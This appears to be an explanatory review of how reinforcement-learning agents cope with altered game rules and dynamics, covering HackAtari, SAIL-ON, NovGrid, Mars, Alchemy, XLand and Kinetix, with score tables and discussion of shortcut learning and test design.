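The table shows seven of the variations. Each cell gives the score in the original game and then in the variation. The last column is for a version of PPO that, instead of the ordinary picture, receives a mask marking where the objects are. That agent trained for only 40 million frames.

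| Change | People | PPO, pixels | IMPALA, pixels | PPO, object mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing: player turns red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → 96 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 256 |
| Pong: lazy opponent | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway: all cars stop | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stop | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 290 → 4 |
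| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 4,227 → 548 |

The Freeway result is surprising because stopped cars make crossing the road trivial. One possible explanation is that some agents had learned to wait for a nearby car to pass, so they kept waiting when the cars were stopped.

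Some of the scores are easy to misread. Bowling counts as one of the ten big losses even though IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, because the score of random play rose more, from 63 to 90. In the variation of Asterix, people scored 15 times as much as in the original, but random play scored nine times as much, so much of the gain probably came from more generous scoring. Blüml and colleagues report that IMPALA's overall performance across the variations stayed above that of expert players. However, the experts' scores come from the original games, so this doesn't mean that IMPALA would beat experts at the variations.

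### Colour changes and gameplay changes

Some colour changes were enough to ruin the pixel-based agents' performance. In Breakout, PPO scored 413 when all the bricks were red, slightly more than in the original, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red. In the shooting game River Raid, a new colour scheme cut its score from 16,186 to 368, below the score of about 1,476 that random play gets with those colours.

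These colour changes barely affected the agent with the object mask. It scored 256 in Breakout with the red paddle and ball, and 7,850 in River Raid with the new colours, down from 7,958 with the original ones. This is as expected, since its input shows where objects are but not their colour. Its robustness to these changes therefore comes from the design of the mask rather than from training.

The mask helped less reliably with gameplay changes. With it, the agent coped much better with the lazy opponent in Pong, but it scored nothing in Freeway with stopped cars and almost nothing in Frostbite with stationary ice. Other object-based agents had similar trouble. Of these, ScoBots, which choose actions with decision trees that operate on objects, did best overall, losing less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. Blüml and colleagues conclude that seeing objects helps but isn't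 sufficient. Their results support this, because an agent can know where a car is without knowing what to do when the car stops moving.

### People could learn during the test

The comparison with humans is less fair than the paper's title suggests. People had 15 minutes with each variation and could learn throughout. The networks' weights were frozen, and each agent saw only the last four frames, so it had almost no memory with which to adapt. People also had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and, in many cases, other games, while each network knew a single game. People may also have known what to expect, since the sample instruction page for Freeway says "All cars are stopped."

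The order of play is another problem, because everyone played the original first and some of the improvement may come from practice. No group spent the last 15 minutes on the original game, which would have shown how much. Practice probably explains little of the fivefold rise in Kangaroo scores, but it could explain much of the modest rise in Pong or in Space Invaders (from 238 to 287). Using only each person's first attempt at a variation would also have made the comparison closer to the agents' situation.

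These objections don't undermine the evidence of shortcuts. A player who can hit the ball in Pong doesn't need to adapt when the opponent stops moving, and a Boxing player doesn't need new tactics after a change of colour. In such cases a frozen network could have done well by playing as before, so the agents' failure shows that their skill depended on details that shouldn't matter. The human scores add little to this argument, but they matter more in games like Frostbite, where it's less obvious that the variation is easier.

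Kangaroo is weaker evidence. Players can earn points there by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys removes one source of points, and agents that had specialised in punching scored zero. The same applies to Seaquest without its enemy submarines and sharks, where the remaining task is to rescue divers. Blüml and colleagues describe the Kangaroo agents as misaligned with the aim of saving the baby, but the agents had been maximising the reward they were given, and the variation removed most of it. Their failure shows that they had not learned a second way to score, which is a different problem from misunderstanding how the game works. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, which makes scores hard to compare.

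HackAtari's agents had no chance to train on the altered games, so the results also don't show that they were unable to learn them. Farebrother and colleagues' Freeway agents did badly in a busier mode, but once they could train on it, they learned it much faster than new agents did.

### Follow-ups in 2026

JAXtari replaces memory editing with newly written copies of the games. Because the rules are in readable code, researchers can move Kangaroo's ladders or turn a bonus into a penalty. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO on 15 of these games and tested it on modified versions without retraining. PPO performed worse on most of the modifications, including some that simplified the game. This repeats the main 2025 finding with different software, but with only one of the algorithms.

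Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, found that object-based agents depend heavily on how they receive positions. Such agents usually get each object's coordinates on the screen. Derstroff and colleagues instead subtracted the player's position *p* from the position *q* of every other object. If the whole scene moves by *d*, nothing changes for the agent:

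(*q* + *d*) − (*p* + *d*) = *q* − *p*

They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari variations of ten. When the agents received positions as screen coordinates, one using a transformer (a network that weighs the relations between its inputs) lost 30% of its performance, and one with a simpler network lost 62%. With relative positions, the losses were 4% and 7%. Object-based agents in the 2025 study may therefore have done poorly partly because of how they received positions, though relative positions mainly make agents tolerant of shifted scenes by design.

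An ordinary pixel-based PPO agent also lost only 7% on these variations, which is hard to reconcile with its collapses in the earlier study. The difference may come from the choice of games and variations, or from the averaging method, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarter of the results and can hide a few total failures. The same kind of agent lost 88% when the team only shifted the picture. A single percentage for "robustness on HackAtari" therefore means little without a list of the variations tested.

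Neither study trained agents on several variations of a game and then tested them on one they had not seen. Delfosse and colleagues say that JAXtari makes such training practical, since PPO can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor, but they present it only as a possibility. *PlayTrain* (2026) comes a little closer. It uses a language model to write Atari-like games and variants that alter their parameters, structure or appearance, and it includes training curves for PPO and IMPALA on both. Those curves show how well agents learn the versions they train on, but not how well they would play a version held out of training.

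## Rules changed without warning: SAIL-ON, NovGrid and Mars

HackAtari tested agents with frozen weights on altered games, so the agents had little means of recovering if they failed. Other tests let an agent learn one world, then change the rules and let it keep playing. A tester can then measure whether the agent detects the change, how far its performance falls and how long it takes to recover.

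### SAIL-ON: noticing a change and coping with it

DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, started its SAIL-ON programme on this problem in November 2019 and planned to run it until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty* (2020). The call for proposals, DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines a situation as novel if it violates a stated or unstated assumption about the agents, the environment or how they interact. It criticises earlier research in which the same people built the agents and invented the changes used to test them. In SAIL-ON, some teams built games with software that generates changes, and other teams built agents to play them.

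The games included Monopoly, Science Birds (a research version of Angry Birds, in which the player catapults birds at pigs) and Polycraft, a modified Minecraft. *NovelCraft* (2022) describes a Polycraft task in which the agent has to gather wood and rubber and make a pogo stick. This takes a plan of roughly 60 actions.

A working group sorted the possible changes into eight levels. In the game with crates and a hatch, they could look like this:

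| Level | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Objects | Some crates are too heavy to push |
| Agents | A second character appears and pushes crates too |
| Actions | Walking backwards now pulls a crate |
| Relations | The hatch is always behind a row of crates |
| Interactions | Crates that touch stick together |
| Rules | The floor is icy, so everything slides further |
| Goals | The player scores by lining the crates up |
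| Events | The hatch closes after 50 moves |

The sixth level is "rules" in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) and "environments" in *NovPhy* (2023). DARPA acknowledged that its first draft might list the levels in the wrong order. The evaluators separately graded changes as easy, medium or hard.

DARPA wanted one score for identifying a change and another for responding to it, both measured against how much the agent has seen since the change. In one of its examples, sevens suddenly become wild in poker, and the tester counts the hands played from then on. Measures that *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) lists include the percentage of trials in which the agent detects the change correctly, the average number of instances it needs to do so, and its performance afterwards. (AutumnBench, a later benchmark, makes detecting a change a task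 of its own.)

*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) describes a test of novelty detection in people. Twenty volunteers got used to ten ordinary Angry Birds levels and then played 15 altered ones. In some of the altered levels, the pigs fell more slowly. The researchers counted how many shots each player needed to notice a change and asked the player to describe it, which helps rule out lucky guesses.

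### Monopoly with hidden changes

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) reports how an agent built by Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues did in one SAIL-ON evaluation. In each trial, the agent played 100 games of Monopoly against three computer players programmed by the evaluators. A change appeared in one game and stayed in all the later games. The evaluators did not tell the developers which changes were possible.

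The agent looks one move ahead and rates the resulting position by adding up four amounts: the value of its property, its expected rent income minus expected rent payments over the next few turns, the same difference over the longer term, and what it could earn by completing a colour set. Rents, prices and the odds of each dice roll are parameters in this calculation. When the values the agent observes differ from the ones it expects, it updates the calculation, so it adapts without retraining a neural network.

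The evaluators used three kinds of change: new types of property or action (new classes), different quantities such as rents (changed attributes), and properties moved around the board or into other colour sets (rearrangements). A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. Each cell gives the agent's figure, then its best competitor's.

| Change | Trials in which it detected the change | Games won |
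|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76%, 64% |
| New classes, easy | 40%, 20% | 71%, 58% |
| New classes, medium | 47%, 20% | 65%, 62% |
| New classes, hard | 48%, 24% | 29%, 43% |
| Changed attributes, easy | 90%, 80% | 70%, 62% |
| Changed attributes, medium | 90%, 90% | 94%, 69% |
| Changed attributes, hard | 75%, 20% | 62%, 46% |
| Rearrangement, easy | 52%, 3% | 75%, 58% |
| Rearrangement, medium | 32%, 13% | 78%, 51% |
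| Rearrangement, hard | 32%, 20% | 82%, 68% |

Detecting a change and coping with it were quite separate abilities. The agent detected the hard rearrangements in only 32% of trials but won 82% of its games, probably because it reads much of the current board directly from the game state and so can play well on a rearranged board without reporting a change. It detected the hard new classes more often but won only 29% of those games, barely more than the 25% that each of four equal players would win. The best competitor won 43%, so it was possible to do better.

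In three of the nine conditions, the agent won more often after the change than before it. This doesn't necessarily mean it adapted well, because a change that makes the opponents' strategy less effective can raise the agent's win rate even if the agent learns nothing.

### NovGrid: measuring the drop and the recovery

Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, added sudden rule changes to MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which an agent has to reach a goal past doors, keys and lava. At an episode that the tester chooses, the software swaps the old rules for new ones without telling the agent. The goal and the set of available actions stay the same. NovGrid comes with 11 ready-made changes, which Balloch and colleagues sort by their effect on the best solution:

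- A barrier makes the best solution longer. For example, a door now needs two keys, or the agent has to repeat the pick-up command before it works.
- A delta leaves the length about the same. The yellow key stops working and the blue one opens the door instead.
- A shortcut makes the best solution shorter. Lava becomes safe to walk on, or each forward command moves the agent two cells.

Deltas are especially useful for testing adaptation, because extra difficulty can't explain a lower score.

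Three measures summarise what happens after a change. The immediate drop is how far performance falls before the agent learns anything new. The final level is the performance at which the agent settles. The time to recover is the number of steps the agent takes to reach 95% of that level.

Suppose an agent earns an average reward of 0.95 before its key stops working, and random play earns 0.05. Afterwards, the agent's reward develops like this:

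| Steps since the change | 0 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | 250,000 | 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The immediate drop is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, and the final level is 0.90. The agent counts as recovered when it reaches 95% of the final level, or 0.855, which takes 200,000 steps. If the tester instead required 95% of the old level (0.9025), the agent would never count as recovered. The time to recover means little without the final level. A second agent that reaches 0.30 after 50,000 steps and never improves has a threshold of only 0.285, so it would count as recovered four times as fast as the first.

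The name "resilience" can also mislead, because it has two definitions. In the 2022 paper, it is the unadapted agent's margin over random play, which would be 0.10 here. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) uses it for the drop itself, 0.80, so a high number is bad there but good in the 2022 paper.

Balloch and colleagues trained a PPO agent for 500,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid with two keys and a door, then changed which key opened the door. Without further training, the agent scored 0.05, compared with zero for random play. It scored 0.22 after one more episode of training and settled at about 0.8 after roughly 300,000 steps. The agent improved through updates to its weights, so this was retraining rather than in-context adaptation.

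Balloch later compared PPO with two agents that have world models. DreamerV2 learns a neural network model and trains its policy entirely on play simulated by that model. WorldCloner, which Balloch helped to develop, uses explicit rules that predict what an action will do under given conditions, and revises them when they fail. The table gives the number of steps each agent needed to recover on 8-by-8 grids, averaged over three runs.

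| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |
| Lava becomes safe (shortcut) | 139,000 | never | 83,000 |

World models helped a lot when the old solution stopped working, but the agents still needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn about one key or one patch of lava. When lava became safe and opened a shortcut, DreamerV2 had not found it after 2.5 million steps. Its world model still predicted that lava was deadly, so it kept to the old route, which still worked, and never gathered the evidence that would have corrected the model. Its performance did not drop, so it did perfectly on the first measure.

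The reward gave the agents little reason to look for a better route. An agent that reaches the goal in *t* steps on this grid earns 1 − *t*/640. The shortcut reduced the route from about 18 steps to about 6 but raised the reward only from 0.972 to 0.991.

Balloch tested whether more exploration would help, using ten ways of adding it to PPO. Adding random noise to the network's weights cut the average recovery time after a key change from 1.5 million steps to just under a million, but this method often failed to find the safe lava. The averages also leave out runs that never settled on a solution, which makes unreliable methods look better than they are.

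### AbideGym: a change within the episode

NovGrid changes the rules between episodes. *AbideGym* (Aryan, Liu and Childress, 2025) describes a version of MiniGrid's key-and-door game whose rules change while the agent is playing. If the agent goes more than a set number of steps without moving, the key stops working and a coloured tile appears, which unlocks the door when the agent steps on it. If the agent stays still for even longer, the grid grows from 4 by 4 to 6 by 6 cells and the agent goes back to the start.

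An agent with frozen weights could pass such a test only by using its memory or by having a policy that already covers both situations. In-context reinforcement learning aims to train agents that use their memory in this way. AbideGym has no published scores for any agent, and its design has weaknesses. An agent that keeps moving will never trigger the change, whether it is competent or just walking in circles. The software also provides a variable that indicates whether the change has happened, which a tester would have to hide to find out whether the agent can detect the change itself.

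### Mars: when common sense misleads

A language model knows a lot about games before it plays one, so a new game with sensible rules may test its memory more than its ability to learn. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, turned this knowledge into a handicap. They altered Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft, in which the player tries to unlock 22 achievements such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and finding a diamond. They changed three parts of it:

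- Terrain: trees may grow near sand, and lava may be safe to walk on.
- Survival: cows may attack the player, and eating a plant may make the player hungrier.
- Task dependencies: mining stone may yield diamonds, and a table may cost two diamonds instead of wood.

The objects and achievements stay the same, and a program checks that every achievement remains possible. Tang and colleagues used seven altered worlds and the original. A player earns 1 point per achievement, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost.

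| Agent | Original | Terrain | Survival | Task dependencies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained in each world | 1.9 | −0.1 | −0.6 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained only in the original | 11.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4, reasoning before each action | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, writing down rules | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 |

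The two DreamerV3 rows help separate the difficulty of a world from a failure to transfer. DreamerV3 scored 8.8 after a million training steps in the world with changed task dependencies. The agent trained in the original world lost 8.5 points when moved there, and greater difficulty accounts for about 2.7 of them. It lost the other 5.8 because it had not learned the new rules. Skilled Crafter players scored 16 to 18 after five episodes of practice in the altered worlds.

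The GPT-4 scores come from a January 2024 version of the model and are out of date, but the reasons for its failures are still instructive. The agent in the last row wrote down the rules it inferred during five practice episodes, but it recovered at most 28% of the true rules. In one case, it mined a diamond, received coal, and recorded that mining a diamond yields a diamond. In another, it correctly noted that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to collect more wood.

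Telling GPT-4 the new rules only partly restored its performance. In a world with altered survival rules and task dependencies, it scored 1.5 on its own and 4.9 when Tang and colleagues gave it the rules, compared with 7.7 in the original world. Reminding it of the ordinary Crafter rules changed its score only slightly in most worlds, but lowered it from 5.0 to 1.8 where only the task dependencies had changed. Mars did not test whether the model could detect a change, because the prompt told it that some mechanics differed from Minecraft's.

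Later work has focused on giving language models a better world model. In *WALL-E 2.0*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict whether each action would succeed, compared the predictions with what happened, and turned the lessons into short programs that correct future predictions. They report that their method scored at least 61.7% higher on Mars than the earlier methods they compared it with.

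Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoleWorld*, used a current model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to extract general roles from play in the original world, such as "something that yields a resource when mined". A second model (GPT-5.6 Luna or the much smaller Qwen3-8B) then plays in the altered worlds without any practice there, and works out which object has which role. For each combination of hypotheses *H*, the system multiplies its previous probability by the probability that *H* gave to the latest outcome, *L_t*(*H*):

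*P_t*(*H*) ∝ *P*_{*t*−1}(*H*) · *L_t*(*H*)

If the system expected wood and got coal, it first revises the details of the object's role. It reconsiders the role itself only if the kind of outcome was wrong, for example if an object it took for food attacks the player. Xiao and colleagues report that this approach generalises robustly to worlds where objects behave very differently. The model's weights stay fixed and the surrounding software stores the memory, so this is in-context adaptation in the broad sense.

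The method also keeps the set of roles and the general rules fixed, so it covers only changes that can be described in those terms. This suits Mars, which mostly reassigns familiar functions to different objects, but it would be a serious limitation in a game with a mechanic that the original world never contained.

### Preparing for changes in advance

Developers who know the list of possible changes can build an agent to handle them, a practice that DARPA's call criticised. Balloch's agents received no information about the changes in advance, but Balloch had helped to design both NovGrid and WorldCloner. WorldCloner's rules refer to object colours, the agent's inventory and whether a door is locked, which are the features that matter when a different key starts to work. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how it would handle changes that its developers did not foresee. The settings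 of Mars's seven worlds have also been public since 2024, although a tester could use its software to generate new ones.

Hidden changes are a better safeguard. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, explain that their Monopoly simulator keeps agent development separate for this reason. But developers can still guess what will change. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not know the list of changes, yet they equipped their agent to notice extra dice, dice with more sides, and loaded dice. This is legitimate, and broad preparation is part of what makes an agent adaptable, but a good score may reflect the developers' foresight about Monopoly more than the agent's ability to learn. The agent's collapse on hard new classes fits this explanation, since a parameter for rent doesn't help with a type of property or action that nobody anticipated.

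To make guessing harder, DARPA preferred software that generates unpredictable changes to software that picks from a large fixed set. Because of the secrecy, though, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues never learned what the hard new classes were, so they could not work out why their agent lost.

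## Agents trained across many dynamics: Alchemy, XLand and Kinetix

The agents in NovGrid needed hundreds of thousands of steps to learn that a different key now opened the door. They had trained in a world whose rules stayed the same, so their training didn't reward learning new rules quickly. Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) trains an agent in many environments with different rules and rewards it for adapting quickly to each new one.

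### Two loops

In the inner loop, an agent with memory plays the same environment several times in a row. Its weights stay fixed, but it keeps its memory from one attempt to the next. In the outer loop, a training algorithm adjusts the weights so that the agent collects more reward over the whole series, and then draws another environment. After training, only the inner loop remains, so all further learning happens in the network's activations, which is called in-context reinforcement learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* describes the usual hypothesis that this works because running the trained network amounts to running a learning algorithm on the contents of its memory.

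The experiments below call a single attempt a trial. If *G_i* is the return in trial *i*, and *p*(*M*) is the distribution from which training draws environments, the outer loop looks for the weights *θ* that maximise

*J*(*θ*) = E_{*M*∼*p*(*M*)} [*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G_k*]

The expectation also covers chance events during play. Because the sum runs over all *k* trials, giving up reward early can raise an agent's total if what it learns brings in more reward later. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes another version, in which the first *k* trials are unscored practice and only the next one counts.

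In the corridor with reversed controls, memory across trials saves steps. An agent that tests a key in its first trial needs 4 steps on average. If it remembers what the key does, it needs 3 in every later trial, so five trials take 16 steps on average. An agent that forgets everything between trials needs 20 on average.

### Alchemy: the evidence was there, but the agents didn't use it

*Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a 3D game in which the player dips stones into potions to make them more valuable and then drops them into a cauldron. A stone is worth −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. Each trial lasts a minute and provides three stones and twelve potions. The "chemistry", the set of rules that govern the potions, stays the same for ten trials, and then the game draws a new one. A red potion might make stones larger in one series of trials and change their colour in the next.

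Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what the red potion does also knows what the green one does. A good player would learn these regularities over many series and use them to identify each new chemistry in a few moves.

Wang and colleagues compared two trained agents, IMPALA and VMPO, with three hand-programmed players. The random heuristic dips a stone into random potions until the stone is worth 15 points, then starts on another. The ideal observer tracks every chemistry that fits its observations and searches for the best moves in the current trial. The oracle is given the chemistry from the start.

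| Player | Average score over ten trials |
|---|---|
| IMPALA | 140 |
| Random heuristic | 146 |
| VMPO, symbolic version | 155 |
| VMPO, 3D version | 156 |
| Ideal observer | 284 |
| Oracle | 289 |

The ideal observer scored only four points less than the oracle, so having to discover the chemistry barely lowers a good player's score. The trained agents did about as well as the random heuristic. By the tenth trial, VMPO's own moves had revealed most of the chemistry, but the agent did not act on that evidence and used as many potions as in the first trial.

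The symbolic version replaces the 3D world with a list of the stones and potions, and the agent chooses which stone to put where. VMPO scored no better in this version, so difficulties with seeing and moving can't explain its failure to learn the chemistry. When Wang and colleagues gave it the current chemistry as an extra input, its score in the symbolic version came close to the ideal observer's. The same input helped much less in the 3D version unless they also supplied the symbolic description of the scene. Perception was therefore a second obstacle, but it mattered only once the agent was given the chemistry.

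When Wang and colleagues trained the network to also predict how many stones and potions of each kind were present, its score on the symbolic game approached the ideal observer's without any extra information at test time. The network was evidently capable of adapting in context, but it had not learned to do so from reward alone. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later reported significant improvements on symbolic Alchemy with an agent that plans ahead using a learned model.

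Alchemy has 167,424 possible chemistries, and the agents in the 3D version trained on 4.44 million series, an average of more than 26 per chemistry. Most of the test chemistries, though hidden from the agents, had therefore appeared in training. This makes the agents' failure more striking, but even a high score would not have shown that they could adapt to rules outside the training set.

### XLand 2.0: a grammar for rules

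DeepMind's XLand is a much larger family of tasks. In the original version, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a task combines a game, a 3D world to play it in, and any other players. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added production rules, each with a condition and a list of new objects that appear when the condition is met. For instance, if a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. A game can have several of these rules, and this version, XLand 2.0, has more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks.

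The game can hide a whole rule or only part of it, such as one of the objects. The agent then has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs. But the agent always receives the goal in a formal language, along with the information that a hidden rule exists. Unlike an agent in NovGrid, it therefore has information about what kind of thing it must find out.

Bauer and colleagues trained an agent called AdA on series of one to six trials, each 10 to 40 seconds long. Three parts of the method mattered a lot:

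- Curriculum. Most random tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. One method admitted a task only after comparing AdA's score with that of a player who does nothing. A better one kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to fall furthest short of what was possible in the last trial. Both clearly beat sampling tasks at random.
- Memory. AdA uses a transformer that can look back over earlier trials. An ordinary recurrent network, which has to compress its past into a single running state, did not learn to adapt. Adding a mechanism for looking up stored past states recovered most of the difference.
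- A teacher. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned to imitate a smaller trained agent. Without this, a network with 265 million transformer parameters did worse than one with 23 million.

The tests used 1,000 generated tasks and 30 single-player tasks that the team wrote by hand, none of them in the training set. AdA's weights stayed fixed, but it improved with more trials on over 80% of the generated tasks, with most of the gain coming between the first trial and the second. In the hand-written task "Wrong Pair Disappears", it tried combinations of objects in the early trials, found one that worked, and then repeated it faster. After eight trials, it did almost as well as a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks.

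Improvement from trial to trial is much better evidence of in-context adaptation than a single score on new levels. The task and the agent's weights stay the same across trials, so the improvement has to come from what the agent remembers. However, AdA agents trained on up to six trials stopped improving after about 13 trials. Raising the training maximum to 24 trials, and lengthening the memory to match, let agents keep improving for more than half an hour of play.

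Human players also tried the 30 hand-written tasks. The median scores of both AdA and the people rose over the trials, and AdA's rose at least as steeply on most tasks. The people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores, so Bauer and colleagues also divided each group's results by its own maximum. This makes the two curves easier to compare but removes any difference in how well the groups played. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how fast each group improved than of its skill. AdA solved some tasks that people could not, probably because the controls were demanding. It failed a few that people solved, including "Spacer Tool", which requires using one object to move another, a situation that is extremely rare in XLand.

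### Kinetix: new machines, familiar physics

In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. The goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one, and the agent controls any motors and thrusters in the level. A level might contain a car, a walking robot or a pinball machine.

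Here too, most random levels are useless, and many are impossible. The curriculum therefore prioritizes levels with a high value of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's current success rate. The value is 0.25 for a level the agent solves half the time, 0.09 for one it solves 90% of the time, and zero for one it always or never solves.

Matthews and colleagues trained the agents for five billion steps, then tested them on 74 hand-designed levels. Without further training, an agent solved most of the small levels and some of the medium ones. Progress on the large levels was slow and uneven. An agent that trained on large levels without the curriculum did worse than random play.

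Kinetix also tested whether the agent would steer various machines towards a target placed out of reach above them. It did so very well with a car and a thruster-driven machine, a little less well with a snake, and only to some extent with 2,000 randomly assembled bodies. This suggests that it had learned something about how to move bodies in general.

These results are zero-shot in the strict sense because the agent has nothing to discover. It has no memory, but it sees the position, speed, mass and friction of every object, and every level obeys the same laws of physics. Running a motor may lift an arm in one level and turn a wheel in another, but the agent can see what the motor is attached to. Kinetix therefore tests whether an agent can apply known dynamics to unfamiliar machines, unlike Alchemy and XLand, which test whether it can discover unknown dynamics.

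Matthews and colleagues also tested fine-tuning, which changes the agent's weights. They took an agent trained on random medium levels, fine-tuned it on each large hand-designed level, and compared it with agents that learned the level from scratch. The pretrained agent usually learned much faster, although it learned more slowly on one level with a thruster and large obstacles. The clearest gain came on "Car-Ramp", where a car has to back away from the target to gather speed for a jump. An agent trained from scratch didn't reach the target once in a billion steps. A general agent that had never seen the level succeeded about 5% of the time, which was often enough for it to learn from those successes during fine-tuning and soon solve the level reliably. Matthews and colleagues stress that general training made an otherwise unsolvable level solvable in only two of the 74 cases.

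### When varied dynamics don't require adaptation

Training and testing on many dynamics doesn't guarantee that an agent has to infer anything. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure what is left to infer. Let *θ* be the hidden parameter, such as the direction of a wind. Their "predictive headroom" is the mutual information

*I*(*θ*; *s′* | *s*, *a*)

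which is how much knowing *θ* would improve the best possible prediction of the next state, given the current state and action.

In one example from Smirnov and colleagues, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. If all positions and winds are equally likely, knowing the wind adds 0.87 nats of information. In recorded play with random actions, it added only 0.08. The wind had usually blown the agent against a wall, so the agent's position already revealed the wind, and the wall also blocked some of the wind's effect. When they moved the agent to a random place every two steps, the figure rose to 0.72 with the same winds.

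An agent without memory could therefore do well in such a test by reacting to where it is. Kinetix has zero headroom by design. Alchemy's reference players provide a similar check for a whole game, since the gap between their scores of 146 and 284 points shows how much an agent can gain by working out and using the chemistry.

The choice of what to hold out also matters. Dark Room, a common test of in-context reinforcement learning, hides a goal in a 10-by-10 grid. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (2026) follows the usual practice of training on 80 goal positions and testing on the other 20. The dynamics never change, so this tests whether an agent has learned to search for new goals but not whether it can adapt to new dynamics.

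### Behavioural foundation models in unseen dynamics

A behavioural foundation model learns many behaviours from recorded play without rewards. A tester then supplies a reward function, and the model picks a suitable behaviour without further training. Di Ventura and colleagues use this setting, varying the goals while keeping the dynamics fixed.

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) showed why such models fail when the dynamics vary. The standard method, forward-backward representation (FB), predicts where each behaviour will lead. If the recordings come from several environments, FB averages its predictions across them. When the open door is on the left in one layout and on the right in another, the average may lead the agent into the wall between them. The paper's method, Rotation-FB, infers the current environment's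 dynamics from a short recording and keeps behaviours for different dynamics apart. The paper also tested a version of FB that receives a label identifying the environment. Each cell gives the score in training environments and then in unseen ones.

| What varies | FB | FB with labels | Rotation-FB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls of a maze | 0.20 → 0.10 | 0.92 → 0.08 | 0.88 → 0.55 |
| Wind direction, for a four-legged walker | 390 → 250 | 780 → 50 | 740 → 640 |
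| Friction, for a robot arm | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.70 → 0.55 |

The labelled version did best in training and worst in new environments, where its labels were meaningless. Rotation-FB kept most of its performance in the new environments. The friction test was the most demanding, because it used values from 0.1 to 0.3 after training on values from 0.4 to 1.0. Still, each test changed only the layout or a single parameter. Rotation-FB also receives a recording of random play from each test environment before it starts, so it is not zero-shot under Kirk and colleagues' definition.

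Grigsby and colleagues combined a behavioural foundation model with meta-RL, so that the agent collects its own evidence during play. They first tested the dynamics-inference component on a simulated humanoid that copies recorded movements. Under wind and gravity beyond the training range, the tracking error was 194.7 for a model trained without such disturbances and 151.6 for one trained with them. Inferring the current dynamics as well lowered the error to 145.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from varied training, which can make a policy robust without making it adaptive.

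### New combinations and new primitives

AdA's held-out tasks were new, but they came from a grammar that the agent had practised on billions of times. Likewise, Matthews and colleagues say that the Kinetix generator can produce their hand-designed levels. It is therefore unclear whether these agents learned to adapt in general or only to recombine familiar parts.

Zighem and Vie (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning Foundation Models Should Already Be A Thing* that the field should concentrate on designing a broad distribution of synthetic environments, an approach that has worked for models that make predictions from tables of data. Ghosh and colleagues' theorem lends this some support, since it requires the true environment to come from the prior, and a wider prior is more likely to meet that condition. Every learner needs expectations of some kind. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found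 that a meta-trained transformer outperformed standard Q-learning on the same data, and attributes this to what the transformer had learned about the family of tasks.

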